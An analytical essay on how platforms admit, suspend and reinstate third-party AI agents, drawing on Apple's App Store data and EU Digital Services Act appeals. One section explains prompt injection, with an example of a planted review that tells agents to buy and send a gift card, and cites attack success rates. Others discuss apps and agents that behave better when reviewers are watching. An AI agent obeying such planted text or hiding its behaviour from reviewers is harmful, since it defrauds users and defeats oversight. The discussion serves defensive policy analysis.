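# How platforms should admit, suspend and reinstate third-party AI agents

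## Third-party AI agents and the three decisions a platform makes about them

A third-party AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that acts on a platform owned by someone other than the agent's operator. These agents shop on retail sites, post on social networks, trade, install add-ons and sign in to people's accounts. The platform's owner has to decide which agents to admit, when to suspend one and what would justify reinstating it. App stores and social networks already have processes for making such decisions about apps and posts. Extending those processes to agents is the obvious first step, but how far they can be extended depends on the assumptions behind them.

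### Agents, deployers, users and platforms

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent as any software system that contains at least one AI model and takes actions in some environment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, adds a loop in which the software plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and plans again. The loop is the important part for a platform because it means that nobody has written down the sequence of actions in advance. An AI agent, then, is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no approval of each step. A script that checks one price every hour is not an agent by this definition, because its actions are fixed in advance.

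The deployer is the person or company that runs an agent and is responsible for it. The user is the person the agent acts for. Someone who runs OpenClaw (open-source agent software) on a laptop at home is both, while a customer of a travel company's booking agent is only its user. The platform is the store, site, registry or exchange where other people offer their agents or set them to work.

Platforms have dealt with automated visitors for decades, mostly by blocking them. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that agents deserve different treatment from the older bots. A typical bot performs one fixed function that no human customer would, such as copying a competitor's prices. A deployer can confine an agent to what its user could do by hand and has every right to do. (It can also do the things bots do, which is why the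 argument doesn't end there.)

### Three ways in

An agent can reach a platform as a product in a store, as a client with its own credentials, or through a user's account.

The familiar way to get a third-party agent is through an app store, such as by installing an assistant that books restaurant tables on a phone. Stores also distribute add-ons that give an existing agent a new skill. The store has the developer's name, a contract and a copy of the software before any customer installs it.

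A client has its own account or a key to the platform's programming interface, which lets software send requests directly instead of clicking on pages made for people. For example, a bakery might use an agent to answer customers' messages on a social network. The network may never have examined the agent, but every request carries the bakery's key, so the network can count, limit or block the requests.

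A shopper may also tell an agent in a web browser to reorder dishwasher tablets. The agent opens the retailer's site, where the shopper is already signed in, and clicks through to the checkout. The retailer may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) explain that the agent asks for no entitlement of its own and only exercises one that the user already holds. They ask who should control the choice of whether to use an agent for this. Delegated access is a tidier arrangement, in which the user grants the agent permission through the platform's own sign-in page, usually by the OAuth standard. That permission is limited in scope and the user can revoke it, but the platform has to offer it first.

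Most disputes are over visiting agents, and Amazon has taken one to court. Zhang and Xu accept that platforms have real reasons to refuse these agents, because automated use adds load, makes fraud harder to detect and can expose other people's data. They also note that refusal protects an incumbent's business model, and that few people will invest in an agent that a platform can shut out once it is built. They propose a compromise that gives agents a protected right of access if they meet a verifiable standard and lets platforms refuse the rest. Their theoretical model and illustrative simulations show that the compromise is coherent, but not whether anyone could run it in practice. Pattison and colleagues favour users more. They would presume access and allow only restrictions proportionate to a concrete risk, though their list of legitimate grounds for restricting access is fairly long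 and includes keeping some forums for humans.

### Gating, suspension and reinstatement

Gating is the decision whether to admit an agent, and with what permissions. The answer usually falls somewhere between full access and refusal. A retailer could let an agent search and fill a basket but require the shopper to place the order. Suspension withdraws an agent's access, for a set time or until further notice. Reinstatement restores access, with or without new conditions. A platform may reinstate an agent because it finds that the suspension was a mistake, or because the suspension was right and the deployer has since fixed the fault.

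A sanction also needs a target, and the narrowest is one running agent. The platform ends that agent's session and leaves everything else alone, which suits a single malfunction. But according to *AI Identity* (2026), one configuration of an agent may run as thousands of simultaneous copies, so stopping one copy does not fix a fault that all of them share. Ending a session also does not cancel the agent's registration. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an agent whose access has only been revoked may keep its registration and trusted connections, and remain a dormant threat.

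A platform can instead sanction the user. Pattison and colleagues report that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, threatened to ban any user experimenting with OpenClaw-style automation. This is the easy choice with visitors, because the platform can identify the account even when it can't identify the agent. But a ban is harsh on a user who had no idea the agent would misbehave and who could lose years of messages or purchases along with the account.

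App stores normally sanction the deployer. Under Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, a developer who tries to trick the review process loses both the app and membership of the developer programme, which affects every user of that developer's other products.

The broadest suspension covers every agent built on a given model. The argument for it is that copies share their flaws. Reid and colleagues write that one flaw can repeat identically across a whole population of agents, which has no equivalent in a workforce of separate people. The drawback is that careful deployers are suspended along with careless ones. Such a suspension is also hard to carry out, because outsiders generally can't tell which model an agent runs on unless shared rules require disclosure.

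To choose among these targets, a platform must know who did what, and the usual identifiers are poor at showing that. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an OAuth token can't link an agent's activity across services, or link the helper agents it creates to the agent that created them. Internet addresses don't reliably identify a single running agent either. The paper proposes an agent ID, a unique identifier for each running agent that could also carry certifications. Without something like it, platforms will tend to punish whichever target they can identify.

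### What app review and appeals take for granted

App review assumes that the software tested is the software that users will run. Apple requires submissions to be final versions, forbids hidden or dormant features, and bars apps from downloading code that introduces or changes features. In a rejection notice under *Guideline 2.5.2*, Apple objected to code "designed explicitly with the capability to change your app's behavior or functionality" after approval. Apple acknowledged that the developer might not be using that capability, but having it was enough for rejection. These rules guard against developers who show reviewers harmless behaviour and change it after approval.

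Appeals on social media assume instead that a second reviewer can look at the same thing as the first. Meta's *Appealed content* (2022) describes the procedure for Facebook and Instagram. When a person contests a removal, a reviewer examines the post again. If that reviewer disagrees with the removal, the post goes to one more reviewer, who makes the final decision. The post stays the same throughout, so reviewers don't need to reconstruct any past behavior.

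### Why agents strain both

An agent's behaviour varies even when nothing about it has changed. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks, five times each under identical conditions, and sorted the scores into pass, partial and fail. Depending on the configuration, between 18% and 46% of tasks scored in more than one band. These scores measure competence, and rule-breaking could vary more or less. A few trials can easily miss rare violations. If an agent breaks a rule in one run out of fifty, ten independent test runs will show no violation about 82% of the time (0.98 to the tenth power). The steps an agent takes also vary, which, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) observes, complicates compliance audits.

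Deployers can also change an agent without changing what the store approved. The model usually sits on a server, where its owner can replace it overnight, and the owner of a tool the agent uses can do the same with the tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email or payments, although nobody has shipped new code. It recommends fresh approval whenever tools change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would have model developers signal material changes, such as further training, so that deployers renew their attestations (signed statements that something about an agent is true). Both proposals require repeated checks, which somebody has to pay for. Neither catches differences between test and production behaviour that existed from the start.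 Reid and colleagues caution that an agent that performs well in a test environment may behave differently in production, and that testing can show the presence of a capability far more easily than its absence.

Speed matters mostly for suspension and appeal. Agents act faster than a human reviewer can intervene, and some of their actions are hard to reverse. Taking down a post removes most of the problem, but suspending an agent does not return money it has already sent. Suspending it halfway through a task may also leave its user with an incomplete booking, such as a flight without a hotel.

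The last difficulty is prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it and written to make the agent obey someone other than its user. For example, a product review on a retail site might tell any AI agent that reads it to buy a gift card and send the code to a stranger. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) explains that the attack works because a model given conflicting instructions cannot always tell which ones come from untrusted content. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that language models inherently make no distinction between instructions and data. It calls them an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted component that an outsider can induce to misuse its privileges. Programmers have a dependable fix for SQL injection, an older attack on databases, but The Record quotes the NCSC as seeing "a good chance"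 that prompt injection will never be properly fixed.

It is less clear how often the attacks succeed. In *INFUSE* (2026), which tested models from several families, an AI judge found the agent compromised in 19.6% of attack runs on average, and a stricter automatic check found 15.4%. Users may not notice an attack, because GPT-5 often carried out the planted instructions alongside the real job and completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. By contrast, *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports no successes in 140 multi-step attempts on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

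The second result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Zero successes in 140 independent attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and *BrowseSafe++* notes that a fixed set of attacks understates what an attacker who adapts can do. Attempts are also easy to make in large numbers. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The labs still seem to treat prompt injection as an open problem. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer, Reflection, is co-sponsoring a public bounty for prompt injections with other leading labs.

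Prompt injection makes it hard for a platform to assign fault. The deployer changed nothing, the user asked for something ordinary, and the software is what the reviewers tested. The injected text may even have been on the platform's own page. Suspending the agent can still be right, since it is doing harm, but expelling the deployer or banning the user is much harder to defend.

### Wrongful suspensions, missed harms and the overturn rate

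A wrongful suspension is one that the platform's own rules did not justify. A missed harm occurs when the platform takes no action against an agent even though its rules called for it. A platform could eliminate wrongful suspensions by never suspending any agent, or eliminate missed harms by suspending every agent, so a figure for one error is not very informative without a figure for the other.

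Platforms seldom know either number, but they often know the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that they reverse. This rate isn't a reliable measure of accuracy because it depends on who appeals. The two columns show an example with 1,000 suspensions, of which 100 are wrongful, and appeal reviewers who never make a mistake. The columns differ only in who appeals.

| | Mostly the wrongly suspended appeal | Mostly the rightly suspended appeal |
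|---|---|---|
| Suspensions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful suspensions | 100 | 100 |
| Wrongly suspended parties who appeal | 40 | 20 |
| Rightly suspended parties who appeal | 10 | 500 |
| Decisions overturned | 40 of 50 | 20 of 520 |
| Overturn rate | 80% | 3.8% |
| Error rate among all suspensions | 10% | 10% |

Both platforms are wrong equally often, though the first looks reckless and the second nearly perfect. Ordinary differences in who appeals can produce this gap. A long appeal form might make a platform look worse by putting off people who know they broke the rules. With agents, the platform could instead look better, because a deployer can have software appeal every suspension at almost no cost.

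*AppealMod* (2023), a field experiment on Reddit, shows part of this mechanism. It tested a process that asked people appealing to moderators to complete extra steps. Of 880 appeals in total, moderators granted 42 with the extra steps and 48 without. People whose first message already looked likely to succeed were more likely to finish the steps. The overturn rate is higher when grants are divided by completed appeals instead of appeals begun, even though moderators have become no more or less accurate.

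*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, shows that the number of successful appeals is a lower bound on the number of wrongful decisions, whoever chooses to appeal. In the table, this bound is 40 wrongful suspensions in the first column and 20 in the second, or 4% and 2% of the total. Both bounds are correct, but they are well below 10%. A lower bound can still reveal a broken promise. If a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong and then reverses 47,000 out of a million, its own records show that it broke the promise, unless more than 36.2% of those reversals were not genuine admissions of error. Staying under the promised limit doesn't prove that a platform kept its promise, because it can lower the count by granting fewer appeals.

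The argument depends on the second reviewer judging the same evidence under the same rules, which often isn't the case for agents. If a platform correctly suspends a hijacked agent and readmits it after the deployer patches it, counting the case as an overturned decision would overstate the number of mistakes.

Data on missed harms have the same selection problem. Courthouse News reports that a European appeals body overturned 70% of the refusals to remove reported hate speech that it reviewed. Because this rate covers only disputed refusals, it can't be used to estimate how much hate speech platforms miss.

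To estimate its error rate, a platform has to sample all its decisions, including those that nobody contested. Meta does this for posts. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), staff sample content on which the company has acted and label each item again, sometimes with two people and a third to break ties. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) uses this method and puts the share of correct actions at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. The reviewers work from Meta's own rulebook, so they may share the company's misreadings, a weakness that Agarwal and colleagues stress. Even so, relabeling a sample is a far better guide to the error rate than appeals are. To do the same for agents, a platform would need a record of what each suspended agent did, with enough detail for someone new to the case to judge it months later.

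## Apple's App Store: review before release, removal and appeal

Apple reviews every app before it goes on the App Store, and each year it publishes how many apps it rejected, removed and restored. A store for third-party agents would probably start by copying this process. It works well for faults that a reviewer can see at the time, but much less well against developers who set out to deceive. Apple's counts also don't show how often it punishes honest developers.

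### From submission to termination

A developer submits an app with its store listing and notes for the reviewer. The notes must describe each new feature specifically. Apple also requires full access to the app, so the developer must provide a working demo login if the app has user accounts, and any server the app depends on must be running during the review.

If the reviewer rejects an app, Apple tells the developer how the app breaks the guidelines. The developer can reply through App Store Connect (the website where developers manage their apps), attach screenshots or documents, and submit a corrected version. If the only problem is in the listing, the developer can resubmit the same compiled version of the app. A developer who thinks the reviewer misunderstood the app or treated it unfairly can appeal.

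Apple doesn't hold up bug fixes to an app already on the store because of a guideline violation, unless the violation raises legal or safety issues. This rule looks worth copying for agents, because a platform that blocked every update during a dispute would keep the faulty version in use.

Removal takes an approved app off the store, and the developer can appeal. Termination closes the developer's account and takes down all their apps. Apple often flags an account before terminating it, which gives the developer a chance to respond, though some developers report having no warning. Under Apple's code of conduct for developers, a terminated developer may submit a written statement of planned improvements. Apple may then restore the account if it approves the plan and confirms that the developer has made the changes. Developers can also appeal to Apple's internal App Review Board, giving specific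 reasons for reinstatement.

### The figures for 2025

Apple rejected 23% of App Store submissions (2,093,244 of 9,100,620), according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Most of these rejections had little to do with dangerous software. Apple cited the "performance" part of its guidelines, which covers matters such as crashes, unfinished apps and inaccurate listings, in 1,354,418 rejections, and the safety part in 151,159. One developer's log, Caddora's *17 App Store and Google Play rejections in three months* (2026), records 13 setbacks on the App Store, seven of which concerned the names, words or pictures in the listing.

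Apple approved 387,087 submissions after an earlier rejection. That is 18% of the number of rejections, but the share of rejected apps that Apple eventually approved is probably higher, because Apple may reject the same app several times first.

Removals and terminations are more serious, and developers rarely win appeals against them. AppleInsider's *Millions of apps were denied by Apple in 2024 amid fraud crackdown* and iClarified (2025) give the figures for 2024.

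| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apps removed | 82,509 | 166,899 |
| Appeals against removal | 26,224 | 26,305 |
| Apps restored after appeal | 421 (1.6% of appeals) | 423 (1.6% of appeals) |
| Developer accounts terminated | 146,747 | 193,035 |
| Appeals against termination | 8,132 | 10,127 |
| Accounts restored after appeal | 225 (2.8% of appeals) | 499 (4.9% of appeals) |

Removals doubled, yet the number of appeals hardly changed. This may be partly because 72,271 of the 2025 removals came from a continuing clean-up of outdated apps, and few developers will appeal the removal of an app they have abandoned. But removals for fraud also more than doubled, from 38,315 to 90,608. Perhaps most of the additional fraud removals affected throwaway accounts whose owners found it easier to open new ones than to appeal. Apple doesn't break down appeals by the reason for removal, so this is a guess.

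Apple explains the low success rates in its footnotes by saying that most appeals contest removals or terminations for fraud (or, for apps, illegality), so it rejects most of them. This may well be true, since an overturn rate depends heavily on who appeals, and a scammer loses little by trying. But the explanation is circular as evidence that Apple's decisions are accurate, because whether the developer committed fraud is the question in dispute.

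The fraud label is also very broad. Apple cited section 3.2(f) of its developer agreement, the fraud clause, for 192,702 of the 193,035 terminations. *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*, a post on Apple's developer forum by the makers of an AI photo editor, describes a notice they received under that clause in January 2026. Apple accused them of repeatedly violating the guidelines "in an attempt to evade the review process". Evading review is serious, but most people wouldn't call it fraud. A developer who keeps resubmitting a rejected app in good faith could look much the same to Apple.

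If every restoration corrected a mistake, at least 0.25% of removals and 0.26% of terminations were wrong. The real rates could be far higher. About 183,000 of the developers terminated in 2025 never appealed. If 1% of them were innocent, Apple wrongly terminated some 1,800 more accounts, over three times as many as it restored. The number could also be close to zero if nearly all of them were professional scammers. Apple could estimate it by having different reviewers re-examine a random sample of terminations, as Meta does with posts. The report also has no figures for harmful apps that passed review, or for how long reviews and appeals take.

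The scale of abuse on the App Store is a good reason for fast and harsh enforcement. Apple (2026) says it turned away more than 138,000 developer enrolments in 2025. According to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026), Apple blocked close to 195 million fraudulent reviews and ratings that year. A company facing that much abuse can't give every suspect a long hearing before it acts, but it can still tell them what they are accused of.

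### What persuades Apple to reverse a decision

Under an EU regulation on fairness towards businesses that sell through online platforms, Apple runs a separate complaint channel and publishes the results. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* (P2B stands for platform-to-business) records 48 complaints between July 2024 and July 2025. Apple took 3.96 days on average to process them and reversed its decision in five cases, or about 10%. That rate is higher than in the ordinary appeals, but five cases are too few to support much of a comparison, and the developers who use this channel may not be typical.

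The brief explanations of the five cases are more useful than the rate. In one case, Apple had removed an app over an unresolved violation and restored it after the developer submitted information to address the problem. Two developers whom Apple had flagged for termination kept their accounts after submitting similar information. In the other two cases, Apple investigated accounts it had flagged and found evidence in favour of keeping them. So in four of the five cases, Apple heard from the developer while the account was still open, although it had already taken apps down.

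The earlier years look similar. Over five reporting periods, Apple received 211 complaints and reversed 22 decisions. Going by Apple's short descriptions, about 15 of the reversals followed a fix, an accepted improvement plan or the settlement of a dispute with another company. Five followed an investigation that produced evidence supporting the developer, and two followed further information from the developer. In most of these reversals, Apple was probably readmitting developers who had put something right rather than acknowledging its own error, so the true error rates could be even lower than the low rates calculated above.

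An improvement plan that the platform checks before reinstatement is a reasonable model for agents. Checking would be harder for agents, because one that behaves properly in one test may not do so in the next. The model also depends on the developer knowing what to improve.

### Apps that showed reviewers something else

In November 2026 WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 connected apps and web domains. Many posed as everyday services but hid tools that made sexually explicit deepfakes from photographs. One app, Viefur, advertised AI pet portraits. According to *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026), when someone downloaded an app, it sent a remote server their language, a unique identifier and details of how they had reached the app. The server used this information to select either the advertised features or the explicit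 ones. One trigger for the explicit features seems to have been arriving through a deepfake advertisement on Facebook or Instagram, which an Apple reviewer would not normally do. The researchers didn't work out all the conditions.

Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes WIRED's finding that the network had been publishing apps for around a year, at times dozens a week. In September, researchers found 27 related apps on Google Play, with more than 350,000 downloads in total. Google had removed most of these before WIRED contacted it. Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED sent it details.

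*Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Apple blamed the developers. Apple said that the apps complied with its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers later changed the website from which each app drew its content. Paul Bouchaud of the non-profit AI Forensics, who reverse engineered the apps, described a slightly different mechanism, in which the server picks a version for each visitor. If a developer replaces the content for everyone after approval, a second review will expose the change. If the server picks a version for each visitor, a second review can fail as the first did, unless the reviewer appears to be a customer. Both may have happened, but Apple's statement covers only the first, which is easier to detect.

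Apple's reviewers need to make some effort to pass for customers, because developers can see who connects to their servers. In *From an Uber driver to a solo app founder*, a developer whose account Apple had terminated uses server records to reconstruct a review session almost second by second, identifying Apple's logins by their internet address. The developer wanted to show that the review had failed for technical reasons. A second Apple login cut off the first, and the reviewer's connection then failed seven times. A dishonest developer could use the same records to recognize Apple's reviewers and show them harmless content.

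Apple had tightened its rules on 16 October, about two weeks before WIRED published. A new guideline, 2.5.19, covers apps that deceive reviewers in this way, known as bait-and-switch. Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* that developers of such apps face expulsion from the developer programme as well as removal of the app. Apple also added nonconsensual intimate imagery, including images made with AI, to its rules on user-generated content. Rijo (2026) notes in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* that Apple presents these practices as already forbidden, and that its announcement and the published guidelines differ slightly in wording.

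Michael Tsai, a Mac developer who blogs about the store, objects that tightening a rule does little when the apps were already breaking it. He thinks App Review can only punish bait-and-switch afterwards, not prevent it. That seems right for apps like these. Heavier penalties deter a developer with a business to lose, but Bouchaud describes a single operator behind hundreds of disposable apps and domains. MacRumors reports that Apple also uses AI to flag suspicious changes in app updates for its human reviewers, but that doesn't help when the developer makes the change on a server and submits no update.

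Some harmful apps pass review without any such trick. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* reports on a working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand. They found that 109 could produce nonconsensual nude images, and 16 more refused only some of the attempts. If the apps behaved the same way during Apple's and Google's reviews, the reviewers either didn't try to make such images or didn't object to them. Reviewers of an agent would likewise have to try to misuse it, as well as check that it does what its listing promises.

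### Why the gap is wider for agents

The deepfake network depended on a developer who intended to deceive, but an agent whose model runs on a remote server can change just as much without anyone intending it.

For example, an AI travel agent that previously only searched for flights might start filling in airlines' payment forms after a change of model, and its deployer might not notice. Apple's requirement that developers describe new features specifically wouldn't help, because developers can't describe features they don't know about.

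Inspecting the software also reveals less when the app is an agent. Bouchaud could take the deepfake apps apart and find the call to the server. But an agent's app may be little more than a text box connected to a model, and it calls a server in normal use. Its code may not show what the agent will do when a user asks it to cancel a hotel booking.

Evidence of deceit is harder to interpret for agents than for apps. If a pet portrait app shows one person pets and another person pornography, somebody has built two versions on purpose. Agents routinely give different people different results because they respond to the user's instructions, history and connected accounts. If an agent behaves well for a reviewer but badly for a customer, the cause may be a deliberate trick, ordinary variation or a prompt injection in something the customer's agent had read. To show that the deployer was hiding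 something, the store would need repeated trials in which the agent behaved better whenever it could detect a reviewer.

The obvious remedy is for reviewers to keep testing after approval, using accounts and devices that look like ordinary customers' and sometimes reaching the product through its own advertisements. Testing all 2.2 million apps on Apple's store this way would be very expensive. It is more realistic to do so for AI agents that can spend money, send messages or delete things.

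### Inconsistent and slow reviews

Developers also complain that review is inconsistent. Drawtales' *App Store review in the age of AI* describes a submission that included a screen recording and was functionally identical to a version Apple had approved two days earlier. A different reviewer rejected it with the same standard text used in an earlier rejection. After a complaint and four days of silence, Apple approved it within minutes of starting the review.

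A single story like this can't show how common the problem is. Apple could measure it by having two reviewers independently judge the same sample of submissions, and publishing how often they disagree. For agents, both reviewers would have to judge the same recording, since they might otherwise disagree because the agent behaved differently with each of them.

The evidence that reviews have slowed down is also mostly anecdotal. Tsai wrote about rising review times on the Mac App Store in March 2026, and in November complained that legitimate apps were being delayed. AI coding tools make apps easier to produce, which would plausibly add to the queue. 9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines against apps that ‘do not add value’* quotes Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, as saying in June 2026 that the store receives "well over 1,000 submissions" every hour. But the 9.1 million submissions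 of 2025 already average about 1,040 an hour, so his figure doesn't show how much the load has grown. Apple also warns that repeated rejections for the same violation will make later reviews take longer.

### Notices that name no app, build or date

Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review, has criticized how Apple handles terminations. In a 2026 post that Tsai quotes, Shoemaker admits writing the guidelines and keeping them vague on purpose, because reviewers needed room to judge new kinds of apps and precise rules would have given bad actors something to argue around. But Shoemaker thinks this flexibility works only if the reviewer tells the developer what was wrong. The post describes a termination letter to the developer of an AI photo app. Apple listed several kinds of misconduct that can count as manipulative or misleading without saying which applied, and the letter "names no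 app, no build, no date, and no screenshot."

Shoemaker also complains that since about the middle of 2026, App Review has itself issued terminations under section 3.2(f), with no apparent oversight. In Shoemaker's time, a separate fraud team issued them, and only for offences such as payment fraud and fake ratings. Reviewers frustrated by a developer's repeated resubmissions can now also decide that the developer is dishonest. mobilegamer.biz's *App Store fraud crackdown wrongly nukes accounts and withholds millions from devs* reports an earlier post accusing Apple of withholding millions in payouts from developers it had terminated without evidence.

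Shoemaker no longer works at Apple and can only infer how it now divides the work. The claim that the developers are innocent also comes largely from the developers themselves, and Tsai's article includes no reply from Apple. Apple says in an EU filing, covered by PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*, that software alone never carries out a removal or account restriction. Automated detection came before 62.6% of the measures in that filing, which also covers customers and advertisers. But Shoemaker objects to people judging their own grievances, and having a person make the decision doesn't address that.

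Posts on Apple's developer forum fit the criticism. *3.2(f) triggered* describes how Apple repeatedly rejected an AI roleplay app for "overtly sexual" content without specifying what had to change. The developer altered the images, voice-overs and menus, raised the age rating to 18+ and resubmitted many times, but the account ended up pending termination. *Apple destroyed four years of work and never told us why* reports that the team asked Apple six times over three months what they had done, and that the App Review Board sent them the same template twice. *Received Final Termination Notice While Preparing My Reinstatement Request* reports that the final termination arrived before the developer could submit the request, and doesn't claim that Apple was wrong.

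The developers who post are the ones who feel wronged, and some may be leaving out the worst of what they did. Even so, they and Shoemaker agree that the notices contain little information. Apple was also sending such notices before the change Shoemaker describes. Tsai's *Developer Accounts Removed* (2026) quotes Viktor Seraleev, a developer whose 2023 notice under the same clause didn't identify the offending app either. App Review's power to issue these terminations itself may be new, but Apple's 2025 figures are too early to test that.

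Some secrecy is reasonable, because if Apple explained exactly how it had detected a fake-review scheme, the next scheme would avoid the same mistake. That justifies withholding the detection method, but hardly the app's name, the build number or the date. An innocent developer needs those details to mount a defence, and a guilty one would learn almost nothing from them.

An agent's deployer would need more than this because an agent's behaviour varies between runs. A notice would have to identify the action, when it happened and the account the agent used. Without these details, the deployer can't find the run in its records or tell whether the cause was a bad model update, a hijacking or a mistake by the platform.

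## Appeals against suspensions on social media under EU law

EU law already requires much of what Apple's terminated developers say they lack. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, gives people whose accounts are suspended by an online platform the right to be told why, to complain to the platform for free and to have an outside body review the decision. The law also covers app stores and marketplaces, but most of the evidence on how it works comes from social networks. These networks reverse a large share of the decisions that users contest. But outside review of account bans has mostly failed, because platforms rarely give the reviewers anything to review. This problem would probably be worse for agents, since a series of actions is harder to reconstruct than a post.

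### From the notice to outside review

Article 17 of the DSA requires the platform to give the user a statement of reasons by the time the suspension starts. The statement must give the facts the platform relied on, the rule or law at issue, why the user's content breaks it, any use of automation, and how to contest the decision. It must be specific enough for the user to contest the decision effectively, so a notice that names no app, build or date would seem insufficient.

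The platform does not have to give a statement of reasons if it has no contact details for the user, or if the content is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means spam. A platform that mistakes an agent for a spam bot may therefore believe that it does not have to explain the suspension.

Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform. The platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The article doesn't specify how much of the work a person must do.

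Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, the user can also take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and competent. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform pays the body's charges. Both sides must take part in good faith, but the decision isn't binding. The user can still go to court.

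Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, and to stop processing complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. Platforms must give a warning first in both cases. The article doesn't require a warning before a suspension for breaking the platform's own rules. Platforms' own terms were the basis for 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

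Articles 15 and 24 of the Digital Services Act require platforms to publish how many complaints they received, how long they took to decide them and how many decisions they reversed. Platforms must also publish the outcomes of disputes taken to outside bodies and the share of those rulings they carried out, and send every statement of reasons to a public EU database. Small companies are exempt from most of these duties. A small registry of agent add-ons would still have to give its users a statement of reasons, but would not have to offer a complaint system or outside review.

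### How often complaints succeed

In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the reports that the largest platforms filed for the second half of 2025. The platforms disclosed outcomes for 45.3 million complaints and reversed the original decision, at least in part, in 39.1% of them. That is about 246,000 complaints a day, so staff probably gave most of them a glance at most. The Commission reports a lower reversal rate for the DSA's first two years, 30% of 165 million appeals.

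Reversal rates vary widely between platforms. TikTok reversed 46.2% of the decisions that users contested, Snapchat 11.8% and YouTube 9.6%, while the marketplace SHEIN reversed 93.5%. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA offers to a self-graded error rate. But it depends on who complains, so these figures don't show that YouTube is more accurate than TikTok. Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok's later checks found 97.6% of its automated decisions correct. Both TikTok figures could be right if users rarely complain about removals they know were justified.

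Approval rates also depend on how appeals are counted. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, reports that it approved 42% of user appeals in the second half of 2025, or 47% if duplicate appeals are excluded. None of these totals separates account suspensions from removed posts, so they can't show how often banned users get their accounts back.

Maynard also counts 1,654,304 suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in the same half-year. YouTube imposed 1,516,915 of them. Under Article 23, a platform that imposes this sanction stops processing the person's complaints but doesn't close their account. A deployer whose software automatically contests every suspension could lose the ability to complain about wrongful ones. This seems a reasonable deterrent, provided the platform correctly judges which complaints are unfounded.

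### Outside bodies and default decisions

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the largest set of rulings made outside the platforms. The Appeals Centre handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. When it accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform does not send it within 30 days, the Appeals Centre may decide for the user by default, without judging whether the platform was right.

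Between April 2025 and March 2026 the Appeals Centre made 10,285 decisions, of which 7,378 were defaults. In the other 2,907 cases it saw the content and decided on the merits, overturning the platform 1,714 times and upholding it 1,193 times. Users won 59% of the cases decided on the merits, or 88% of all cases if defaults count as wins.

In the platforms' own reports, by Maynard's count, platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 outside disputes decided in the second half of 2025. That count doesn't separate defaults from rulings on the merits, so many of the losses may be cases in which the platform sent nothing.

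In the Appeals Centre's figures, account suspensions have the worst record. The number of defaults for suspended accounts is estimated by subtracting the other defaults from the total.

| Type of dispute | Decided on the merits | Platform overturned on the merits | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| Removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
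| Reported content left up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |

Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. According to the Appeals Centre, platforms sometimes say they can't find the content, or send only the text of the user's profile. In some cases they argue that Article 21 doesn't cover the repeated sharing of possibly violating content, but the Appeals Centre disagrees.

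The 35% overturn rate is weak evidence about account bans in general, because it comes from fewer than 150 cases and the platforms decided which cases to include. A platform has more reason to send the cases it expects to win. If platforms did this, the true rate of mistakes among disputed bans would be higher. But the cases a platform can easily find may differ from the rest in some other way.

Other outside bodies have similar trouble. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the reports of five of them. It isn't a neutral source, since two of its authors work for User Rights, one of the five, and the others work for a company that sells moderation software. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. But in disputes over restricted content where it expected the platform to supply that content, it made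 66% of its decisions on the basis that information was missing. Where it carried out a substantive legal review, it rejected the platform's assessment in 72.1% of cases.

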